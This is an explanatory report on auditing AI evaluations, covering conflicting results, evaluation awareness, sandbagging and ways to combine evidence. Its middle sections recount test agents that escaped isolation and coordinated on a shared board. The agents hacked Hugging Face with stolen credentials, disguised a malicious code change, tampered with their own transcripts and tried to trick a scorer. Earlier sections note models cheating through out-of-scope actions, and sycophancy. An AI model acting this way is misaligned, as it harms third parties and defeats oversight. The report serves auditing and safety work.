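Auditors also define cheating differently. METR includes exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallows. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI counts any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action a model takes to achieve the task's goal. By this definition, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's runs. A model that exploits an unmentioned bug within its permitted scope has cheated by METR's definition but perhaps not by AISI's. The two organisations could therefore report different cheating rates from the same transcripts.

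### The OpenAI–Anthropic exercise of 2025

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025, each also ran the same tests on its own models. Both relaxed some safeguards outside their models for the exercise.

On OpenAI's factual questions, which the models had to answer without searching the web, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer as much as 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but gave more false answers. The Claude models therefore look much better if the scorer counts only false answers as failures than if she counts refusals too. Both scoring rules are reasonable, because a false answer can do harm and a model that rarely answers is not much use.

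Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better in its simulated scenarios. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more willing to help with misuse. It also found some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users, in every model it studied except o3. OpenAI, the developer, had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic, so the two companies at least agreed that the model family had this problem.

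For most other behaviours, the exercise does not provide two results to compare. Each company ran its own tests on both companies' models, which shows how the models differ on those tests but not whether the other developer had measured its own model correctly. To check that, Anthropic would have had to repeat one of OpenAI's tests on an OpenAI model in the same configuration, and OpenAI would have had to do the same with one of Anthropic's tests on an Anthropic model.

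### Different elicitation

A tester who gives up early may report that a system is secure when a more persistent tester would break it. The US government team changed its mind about the flaws in ChatGPT Agent after combining them with an attack that hijacks the agent itself, and OpenAI reports that the combination worked about half the time. If the team's two conclusions had come from two organisations, they would have looked like a serious disagreement.

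Computing budgets have a similar effect. AISI measured how far models got in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, and reports that they kept getting further as it raised the budget, up to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). The budget is part of the configuration, so the auditor should find it in the test records. The number of prompts a tester tried and discarded is harder to learn from the records.

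Insiders sometimes find more danger than outsiders. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that success on the company's easy challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with Astra, but that no attack succeeded against fully hardened targets. OpenAI, however, found that Astra could combine several vulnerabilities in a hardened operating system to take full control of it. The targets may have differed, or OpenAI's staff may have been better at drawing out the model's abilities. OpenAI's documented success is stronger evidence of what the model can do than Irregular's failures, unless someone finds a fault in OpenAI's test.

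### Changes over time and between observers

Developers update models after release, so an auditor who repeats last year's test may be examining a different system under the same name. OpenAI warns in its system card that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions and differ from those it published at launch. OpenAI also changes its graders and test questions. An auditor who cannot get an archived version should at least rescore the old transcripts with the current grader to see how much of the difference comes from scoring.

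The system may also treat observers differently at the same moment. The best-known reason is evaluation awareness, but there are more ordinary ones. OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make it refuse more readily for users flagged as potentially high risk. An outside tester who sends hundreds of suspicious requests might well get flagged, and would then see a more cautious model than an employee does. To check for this, the tester should repeat a sample of the requests from a fresh account that the developer has agreed to leave unflagged.

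### Errors, omissions and misrepresentation

Developers and outside evaluators both make mistakes. On September 22, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations. AISI made an error in a test it reported in December, in which Astra and a newer model broke into a simulated company network in every completed run. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a fault in the network's router let a model pose as a machine inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Another evaluator with a correctly configured copy of the network might get a lower success rate, and the auditor should not take that as evidence that either evaluator was dishonest.

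Omissions are harder to judge. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that Astra had gone beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in the company's own test. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post on the blog of the security company Socket, points out that the announcement left out less favourable outside findings that appear in the system card. OpenAI published those findings itself, so it did not conceal them, but people who read only the announcement would have got too good an impression.

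To show misrepresentation, an auditor needs evidence that a statement was false and evidence of what the people who made it knew at the time. Anthropic's first answer about training pressure on its models' reasoning was wrong, but the company investigated when METR asked for details and corrected its report. The case would look more like misrepresentation if an email showed that the person who wrote the answer had already seen the contrary evidence.

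Errors that mostly favour the developer can raise suspicion but seldom prove dishonesty. If honest errors were equally likely to help or hurt the developer, ten errors in its favour and none against would occur by chance about once in 1,000 cases. But staff who check bad results more carefully than good ones will correct most of the errors that hurt the developer and miss many that help it, even if no one is lying. The auditor can look for this by asking which results the staff rechecked. Uneven checking is still a serious fault, because it makes the developer's published figures too favourable.

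### Averaging and accusing

Averaging conflicting results, as some teams do, makes sense only when both tests measure the same thing and chance can explain the difference. In the worked example, combining all the original runs gives a failure rate of 2.9%, which is wrong for both sets of scenarios. The developer could also lower this figure by running more of its own tests. Another 9,000 runs at a 2% failure rate would bring the combined rate down to 2.1%, although the agent would be no safer and the tester's result would still stand. METR was right not to average its three time horizons, because the average would not have matched any sensible way of treating the cheating.

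Other auditors make the opposite mistake and treat every discrepancy as deceit. For example, Astra's system card gives AISI's result as 60 of 499 samples, or 12%, whereas Help Net Security later reported 29.2%. Chance is an unlikely explanation unless the second figure rests on very few runs. But the gap alone doesn't show that OpenAI understated the problem, because AISI may have used different scenarios, tested another version of the model or counted different behaviour. The auditor should ask AISI for both lists of runs and both scoring rules before she accuses anyone.

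OpenAI also published two figures for how often GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope, apparently in the same test. The system card gives 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort, and OpenAI's launch announcement gives 48%. The reasoning setting may explain the difference. OpenAI had little to gain from the lower figure, which makes Astra's improvement look smaller.

False accusations hinder an audit. Employees who expect every mismatch to count against them will volunteer less information, and an auditor who has decided that the developer is dishonest may stop looking for the technical fault that caused the difference. But she should not keep inventing innocent explanations if the developer refuses to provide the evidence to test them. If the company won't release the transcripts or the list of runs, she should report the discrepancy as unexplained, name the records she asked for, and base her conclusion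 on the less favourable result until she gets them.

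## When the audited system changes its behaviour or its records

An auditor who uses transcripts to settle a disagreement assumes that they are accurate and that the system would have behaved the same way if nobody had been testing it. In most audits, she mainly has to worry about the people who keep the records. But an AI model may recognise the test and adjust its behaviour, and an agent with enough access may alter the records that all the observers use. Insiders, outsiders and adversarial testers could then all reach the same wrong conclusion.

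### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model can recognise a test and still do its best, so evidence of evaluation awareness is not evidence of sandbagging, which means deliberately hiding an ability.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can tell tests from real use. The models judged 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. The score is the probability of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. Models have improved a good deal since then, so current ones would probably score higher than 0.83.

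The researchers in that study asked models directly, but during an audit a model may notice the test without mentioning it. Even when it writes down its suspicions, they are hard to interpret, as Astra's were in the AI Security Institute's tests.

Sandbagging is harder to measure because the auditor needs to know what the model could have done. In the institute's 2025 auditing game, the researchers knew this because they had trained the models to sandbag. The auditors' poor results show how hard sandbagging is to detect, but not how often ordinary models do it.

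A model that recognises a test does not always behave better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 knew they were taking a cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents used a published paper about the test to guess how its scoring program might catch them cheating. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a model's ordinary behaviour is at least as bad as its behaviour in tests.

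### Comparing tests with ordinary use

An auditor can look for the effects of evaluation awareness by comparing how often a model misbehaves in tests and in ordinary use. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it believes somebody is testing it, and otherwise misbehaves in a share r of its tasks. If it recognises a share t of the tests and mistakes a share m of ordinary tasks for tests, then

rate in tests = r × (1 − t)

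rate in ordinary use = r × (1 − m)

With r = 5%, t = 60% and m = 20%, the model misbehaves in 2% of tests and 4% of ordinary tasks. The auditor would need roughly 1,100 tasks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. She would also have to detect misbehaviour equally well in tests and in ordinary tasks. Testers know what to look for in their own scenarios, but monitoring of ordinary tasks may catch only half the cases. The measured rate in ordinary tasks would then also be 2%, and the model would seem to behave the same in both settings.

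An auditor can compare a model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary work more fairly if she takes tasks from the records of ordinary work and reruns them as tests, with the same tools and permissions. If the model behaves better in the tests, it may have noticed something artificial. If it behaves the same, she has learned less than she might hope, because a model that can't tell tests from real work, and suspects both equally, would also show no gap.

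To detect sandbagging, an auditor can compare the model's test scores with its performance in real use. If it fails easy programming tests but solves harder problems for customers, either it is holding back or the testers drew out its abilities poorly. This comparison hardly helps with the most dangerous abilities, because few users have a legitimate reason to ask for them. Fine-tuning, as in the 2025 game, is more useful there.

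### Three accounts of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through one specified flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into that way. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but many found a shared message board that other agents had improvised on an internal server. The agents worked together to find ways to cheat the scoring program, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

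Hugging Face was the first to write about the attack, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, when it did not yet know whose agents were responsible. It followed with a detailed timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes. OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, the same day as Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research published theirs.

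| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | July 9 to 13 | May to July | Mostly July 7 to 13 |
| Main records | About 17,600 actions, from logs on a sandbox the agents used and from its own platform | Its own systems and staff, plus details from Hugging Face | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files |
| Main strength | Reached its first findings without OpenAI's help | Covers the earlier warnings and the response | Examines the agents' reasoning and cooperation in most depth |
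| Main weakness | Had the agents' actions but not their reasoning | Is reporting on its own failures | Could not investigate what happened before and after |

The best corroboration came from records that the two companies kept separately. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. It had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server in that investigation.

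The timing also matches. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of the agents' actions, or about 44%, took place on July 11. Wijk and colleagues found that traffic on the message board peaked on the same day. Hugging Face's timeline starts on July 9, while OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to July 11 to 13. The dates differ because Hugging Face also counted an earlier stage in which the agents worked through other organisations' infrastructure.

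The accounts differ more seriously on motive. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the benchmark. OpenAI's report likewise describes agents that thought they might find solutions there. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it. Many were already very confident that their task was impossible, in which case an answer would not have helped. In a short summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) lists finding solutions to specific tasks among the agents' other reasons.

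The investigators had better evidence about motive than Hugging Face did, because an agent's actions can look the same under either motive. The motive also affects the remedy, since hiding answer keys more carefully would do little about agents that face an impossible task and believe they can fool the scorer.

Only OpenAI's report covers the missed warnings in any detail. Around May 26 an internal team saw an agent using a message board and forbidden internet access. On June 27 responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On July 5 responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later. These admissions are believable because they embarrass the company, but METR and Redwood had no mandate to check whether OpenAI had disclosed every missed warning.

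### Six days at OpenAI

On July 29 the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part, and what OpenAI used them for;
- what instructions the agents had;
- what they did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned;
- whether they concealed their actions;
- how they worked together;
- whether the benchmark contributed to their behaviour.

Six of these closely resemble questions in METR's framework for investigating incidents, published a day earlier. OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement excluded questions about how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned remedies were adequate.

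The investigators could not query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. So the investigators could read what the agents had done but could not rerun them, for example on a solvable task. They interviewed nine researchers but had to ask OpenAI for any data.

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. The investigators began with about 80 selected transcripts and part of the message board. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts, then the full board late on the last day. In their first report to OpenAI, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data were and had spent little time with the larger set.

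During the second visit, on August 5 and 6, the investigators learned that OpenAI had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. Such a search can easily miss agents that helped in other ways. To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

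OpenAI then collected 1,196 transcripts with a simple search for agents that had used the main board, and invited the investigators back for August 15 and 16. This time they traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set, so they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the messages came from agents outside it. Many transcripts were missing short stretches, so the investigators estimated that the set covered a bit over 90% of activity on the board.

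The extra visits changed the findings as well as the confidence in them. The investigators could now reconstruct how roughly 1,200 agents had used the board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. The investigators also discovered that a code word they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name. Cotra told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that they learned about the complex way the agents had organised themselves only on the last day.

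On the third visit, the investigators also found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts. All the alterations they noticed were small, obvious experiments. They looked for subtler ones and found none, and they argued that if agents had learned to erase every trace of an alteration, some less successful attempts would probably have been visible. This is a good reason to trust the transcripts overall, but it would not reassure an auditor whose conclusion depended on a single passage.

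### AI models as readers

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if each had contained only one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed about 65,000 hours to read all 1,300. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident.

Wijk and colleagues report several problems with their analysis. One AI reader left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. Estimates also depended heavily on the criteria. At least 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts under narrow criteria, and about 50% under looser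 ones.

The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. The AI reader did not make the deception clear. When the investigators had a second AI reader review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents had approved the change. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous". He and his colleagues did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

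The investigators read many passages themselves, but an AI reader had usually selected them. Checking flagged passages is a good way to find false alarms, but it cannot reveal what the AI reader overlooked. The first search for deception missed the altered transcripts, which the investigators found only through follow-up work.

They could not have covered so much material in six days without AI. Their counts of messages and agents are probably accurate enough to show the scale of the incident. Their finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is weaker, because it depends largely on the AI not finding deception, and the AI understated deception in at least one known case.

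### Whether the inquiry was independent

Before the inquiry was finished, OpenAI (2026) described it as a "third-party assessment" that would inform the company's own report. Wijk and colleagues call it an independent investigation. Critics doubt that it was independent. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI dictated the terms, limited the scope to one week and let the researchers study the logs only in its offices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that the study was incomplete because it relied heavily on unreliable AI readers.

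The complaint about a single week is nearly right. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also gives the period as July 7 to 13. The agreed period formally began on June 26, but almost all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later.

Buck Shlegeris made one of the sharpest criticisms, although he runs Redwood, where Greenblatt works. He said the inquiry covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thinks the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure is probably a better guide to how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem. That compromise peaked on July 19, six days after the agreed period ended. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, pointed out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though those industries also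 protect their intellectual property.

The investigators answer that they took no payment, although they accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. They also stress that OpenAI was forthcoming, shared more data when they asked, and brought them in while its own investigation was under way. But they acknowledge that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

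Wijk and colleagues do seem to have reached their own conclusions on the questions they were allowed to ask. They disagreed with the early accounts of motive, and they kept testing the completeness of OpenAI's data until OpenAI gave them a better set. The critics are right that nobody should cite the inquiry as independent support for the rest of OpenAI's account. For example, OpenAI says that the safeguards in its products would have detected the incident. The investigators thought that OpenAI's cybersecurity filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but assessing this was outside their remit. Some of the agreement between the two reports is also repetition, because OpenAI drew on the investigators' work.

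### Protecting the records and checking the readers

Developers can make later investigations easier by sending records, as they are made, to a store that agents cannot reach and staff cannot edit. OpenAI's transcripts had some of this protection. OpenAI recorded them separately from the log files that agents edited, so the edits did not affect them. The message board was less secure because agents had gained administrator access to the systems it ran on by the time OpenAI copied it on July 20. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages in any important way but could not rule it out. Regular copies on a separate system would probably have shown whether they had.

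An affected third party's logs are valuable because the developer did not select them. Hugging Face's logs could help to fill a gap in the investigators' tracing exercise. The investigators started from messages on the board, and nearly all their transcripts came from agents that had used it, so they could have missed an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board. An auditor could instead draw 100 random actions from Hugging Face's timeline and look for each one in OpenAI's transcripts. She should still ask how Hugging Face protected its logs, because the agents had gained extensive access there too.

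Auditors should also have an unrelated model read at least part of the evidence. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, to process real attack data after commercial models refused. It ran the model on its own machines, so neither the attackers' data nor any credentials left the company. A developer worried about data leaving its control could let auditors run such a model on its premises. The auditors could look closely at passages where the two models' readings differ, though unrelated models may still make some of the same mistakes.

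Finally, people should read a random sample of the passages that the models did not flag. If they read 60 and find nothing important, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the unflagged passages contain something important. This wouldn't rule out a rare but serious case, so the auditors should also plant a few known examples and see whether the models find them. If each passage takes an hour to read with its context, three people could finish the sample in 20 hours each.

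## How much confidence agreement should add

Suppose a developer's own team, an outside auditor and an adversarial tester all search a system for a serious flaw, and none of them finds one. Their agreement is reassuring, but how reassuring depends on how often each misses such flaws and whether they tend to miss the same ones. Both effects can be calculated, at least roughly.

### Three clean reports

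Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, which divide the chance that something is true by the chance that it is false. A 20% chance of a serious flaw means odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. When some evidence E arrives,

new odds = old odds × P(E | flaw) / P(E | no flaw)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence should change nothing.

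Suppose the auditor starts with that 20% chance of a serious flaw, which is odds of 0.25. Each observer misses a serious flaw 30% of the time, and nobody raises false alarms. A clean report then has a probability of 0.3 if there is a flaw and 1 if there isn't. One clean report lowers the odds of a flaw to 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, a probability of 0.075 / 1.075, or about 7.0%. Three independent clean reports lower the odds to 0.25 × 0.3³ = 0.00675, a probability of about 0.7%.

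Multiplying by 0.3 each time is correct only if an observer's chance of missing the flaw stays at 30% after the others have missed it. The general rule for a second report is

new odds = old odds × P(E₂ | E₁, flaw) / P(E₂ | E₁, no flaw)

where E₁ is the report the auditor already has. If the second observer just repeats the first one's conclusion, as METR did with Anthropic's staff survey in March 2026, both probabilities are 1 and the odds stay the same.

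Assuming no false alarms is reasonable for a failure that anyone can reproduce, but much less so for judgements about a model's motives. In the 2025 game about sandbagging, the auditors initially accused all three harmless models.

If observers sometimes raise false alarms, clean reports can outweigh an alarm. Suppose each observer raised a false alarm 10% of the time when there was no flaw. Then one alarm and two independent clean reports would give odds of 0.25 × (0.7 / 0.1) × (0.3 / 0.9)² = 0.19, or a 16% chance of a flaw, which is lower than the 20% the auditor started with. But she should weigh the reports this way only if nobody can rerun the test that raised the alarm.

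### A shared blind spot

Now suppose a flaw has a 10% chance of being undetectable to all three observers, perhaps because they all rely on the model's written reasoning and the flaw leaves no trace there. Each observer still misses 30% of flaws overall, so none looks less reliable individually.

1. Let m be the rate at which each observer misses flaws outside the blind spot. Then 0.1 + 0.9m = 0.3, so m = 0.222.
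2. Outside the blind spot the observers miss flaws independently, so the chance that all three miss a flaw is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222³ = 0.110.
3. The new odds are 0.25 × 0.110 = 0.0275.
4. The remaining chance of a flaw is 0.0275 / 1.0275, or about 2.7%.

All three observers miss a flaw four times as often as they would if they were independent. Once one observer has missed a flaw, the second misses it 48% of the time, and once both have missed it, the third misses it 76% of the time.

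| Clean reports | Chance of a flaw, independent observers | Chance of a flaw, 10% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Under 0.001% | 2.4% |

Adding more observers with the same blind spot cannot bring the chance below 2.4%. A fourth observer of this kind would lower it only from 2.7% to 2.5%. A much weaker tester, who misses half of all flaws but independently of the others, would lower it to 1.4%. An audit therefore often gains more from adding someone with different methods than from adding someone with a better record.

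An auditor can look for a shared blind spot by planting flaws. Suppose she plants 40 and each of the three observers misses 12. If their misses were independent, she would expect all three to miss about one of the flaws (40 × 0.027). With the 10% blind spot, she would expect all three to miss four or five. These numbers are small, so she should treat the result as a rough guide.

Planted flaws may also be too easy to find. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) cites an older objection that software testers find planted faults much more easily than natural ones. The auditor also cannot plant a kind of flaw she has not thought of. The clearest real examples of shared blind spots come from outside AI, such as the corrosion that both the operator and the regulator missed at the Davis-Besse nuclear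 plant.

### Arguments with two legs

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have worked on this problem for decades. They often use multi-legged arguments, in which two or more "legs" support the same claim with different evidence or assumptions. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) mentions a real example, the protection software at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station. One leg might concern how well the engineers developed the software, and another what assessors found when they examined the finished product.

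Each leg can fail because its evidence is misleading by chance or because an assumption behind it is false. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, and a 10% chance that the claim is wrong even if the assumption is true. If the auditor pessimistically treats the claim as wrong whenever the assumption is false, one leg leaves a 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19 chance that the claim is wrong, so her confidence is 81%.

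How much a second leg of the same strength adds depends on how often both assumptions are false together.

| Chance that both assumptions are false | Confidence from two legs |
|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% | 89.1% |

In the top row, the assumptions always fail together, so the second leg adds nothing. In the bottom row, the chance that both fail is the same as if they were independent.

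These figures are deliberately cautious because Bloomfield and Littlewood assume that two sound legs are no more convincing than one. If two sound legs made the claim certain, confidence under independent assumptions would be 97.2% instead of 89.1%. They think this may be too optimistic. An auditor can therefore get quite different answers from the same inputs, depending on how she thinks two sound pieces of evidence combine.

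A different type of second leg can help more. A mathematical proof that a program matches its specification cannot succeed by chance, but it is worthless if the specification is wrong. If the specification has a 10% chance of being wrong, the proof alone gives 90% confidence. Combined with the 81% testing leg, it gives 98.1%, provided the two assumptions are independent.

In practice, the assumptions behind different pieces of evidence probably aren't independent. Bloomfield and Littlewood note that if one assumption proves false, engineers may not understand the system as well as they thought, and should trust their other assumptions less. They also cite a study of more than a century of measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light. Physicists were too confident in the accuracy of their measurements, even though colleagues around the world could check their work.

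It helps auditors to write down the main assumption behind each type of evidence. A review of logs relies on the monitor recording what matters, while a red-team exercise relies on the model not recognising the test. These assumptions could fail separately, unless the red team uses the same monitor to decide whether its attacks worked.

### How a second supporting leg can lower confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a two-legged argument that a safety system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 occasions when it has to act. In one leg, engineers test the system and use an "oracle" to decide whether each response was correct. In the other, they prove that the program matches its specification. The oracle and the specification may both be wrong, and an error in one makes an error in the other more likely.

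In a fairly plausible example, each line of evidence alone leaves a doubt of about 12%, and both together leave 4.5%. Adding the second line is clearly worthwhile, although it reduces doubt less than multiplying the two figures would suggest (1.4%).

Whether the errors occur together can greatly change how much doubt remains after both legs succeed. In another calculation, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong. The remaining doubt is 0.02% if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, and 9.8% if it is always wrong in those cases.

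They also found examples in which adding good evidence to good evidence made the claim less credible:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful proof | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

The imaginary expert in this example is almost certain that the specification is right, but thinks there is less than a 1% chance that the program has no faults. If the specification is right, a program with faults almost never passes the proof, but if the specification is wrong, any program passes in the model. A successful proof is therefore almost 120 times more likely if the specification is wrong than if it is right, and it raises the chance that the specification is wrong from 0.03% to nearly 4%.

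This would do little harm if the tests were still as strong as evidence. But in this example a wrong specification nearly always comes with a wrong oracle, which would have let failures through. The chance that both are wrong is 0.04% after the tests alone, but 3.7% after the tests and the proof. The proof supports the program's correctness if the specification is right, but it is also some reason to distrust the tests.

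Littlewood and Wright concede that some of the expert's beliefs in this example look unrealistic, and they don't claim that the effect is common in practice. The effect surprised them even though they had built the model, and they took it as a warning against trusting the output of such models without working out what produces it.

Something similar could happen in an AI audit. Suppose an outside auditor runs an automated grader on 2,000 transcripts and it finds no misbehaviour. The developer then reports a perfect score from the same grader on a test where it normally flags a few harmless answers by mistake. The perfect score may mean that the grader has stopped working, in which case the auditor's own result is weak evidence too. She should test the grader on transcripts with known misbehaviour before counting either result.

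### What a null result rules out

The bound of about 1% after 300 failed attacks comes from a general rule. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

After 1,500 runs without a failure, the limit is 3 / 1,500, or 0.2%.

Stronger claims need many more runs. According to Bloomfield and Littlewood, 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials requires 4,603 successful trials in a row. A single failure raises the number to more than 6,600. An auditor who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million needs about 3 million runs without a failure, which is impractical if a person has to check each one.

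A limit of 0.2% may also be less reassuring than it sounds. If staff give an agent a million tasks a month, that limit allows for up to 2,000 failures.

The limit covers only the conditions the testers sampled. A clean result in 1,500 coding tasks gives very little evidence about web browsing, a version with different permissions, or an attacker who adapts. It also gives little evidence about ordinary use if the model recognised the tests.

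Repeated runs of the same scenario count for less here too. If the testers ran 30 scenarios 50 times each, and every run of a given scenario gave the same result, they would effectively have 30 runs, and the upper limit would be about 10%.

Observers can pool their null results if they tested the same configuration. If three observers each have 500 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.6% for each observer alone and 0.2% for all three together. If one tested coding, another browsing and another email, the 0.2% applies only to the average across equal numbers of the three kinds of task. The failure rate for browsing alone could still be as high as 0.6%.

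More runs of the same tests do not reduce doubt about whether those tests are representative. If there is a 10% chance that they are unrepresentative, and the auditor treats the claim as false in that case, her confidence cannot exceed 90%, even after a million clean runs. As she nears that limit, she would do better to run a different kind of test.

### Estimating how many flaws nobody found

When two groups have each found several flaws, the overlap between their lists can show roughly how many remain. The method, capture–recapture, comes from biology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them and put them back. If few of the fish in the next catch have marks, the lake probably contains many more.

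Suppose the developer finds 20 flaws and outsiders find 15, of which 6 are on both lists. The outsiders found 6 of the developer's 20 flaws, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all flaws, the total is 15 / 0.3, or 50. This simple estimate can be inaccurate with small numbers, so statisticians often use Chapman's correction:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = (21 × 16) / 7 − 1 = 47

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flaws on each list and m is the number on both. Together the groups have found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different flaws, so about 18 remain to be found.

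The estimate of 18 remaining flaws is very uncertain. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 27 to 67 for the total. Since the groups have already found 29, between 0 and 38 could remain. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, recommend reporting an interval for this reason. The estimate also depends on deciding which findings match. If two of the six shared flaws turned out to be different problems with similar descriptions, the estimated total would rise from 47 to 66.

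Chapman's formula allows one group to be more skilled than the other, but it makes four other assumptions:

- Both groups examined the same system, and nobody fixed or added flaws in between.
- They searched independently.
- Within each group's search, every flaw was equally easy to find.
- The auditor can tell when two findings describe the same flaw.

Flaws are usually not equally hard to find, and assuming that they are makes a system look better than it is. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, 20 of them easy to find and 80 hard. The developer finds 12 easy and 8 hard ones, and the outsiders find 10 easy and 5 hard ones. If they search independently, they will on average share 6 easy flaws (12 × 10 / 20) and half a hard one (8 × 5 / 80). The overlap is then about 6, and the formula gives an estimate of 47 flaws instead of 100.

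Sharing leads also makes the estimate too low, because it increases the number of findings the groups have in common. In a two-round audit, only findings from the first round, when the observers worked blind, are suitable. If the groups divide the work, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high. Flaws that neither group can find do not affect the overlap, so this method cannot detect a blind spot they share.

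Software engineers have tried capture–recapture many times. Briand and colleagues trace its use in software testing to the early 1970s. Researchers introduced it in 1992 for inspections, in which people read a document or program to look for faults, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004).

Capture-recapture estimates of defect totals have usually been too low. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam attribute this to assumptions that software inspections do not fully meet, and propose a correction based on past experience. Briand and colleagues tested six estimators on documents in which NASA software professionals had looked for between 15 and 29 known defects. The estimators tended to underestimate the total, and none was satisfactory with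 fewer than four inspectors.

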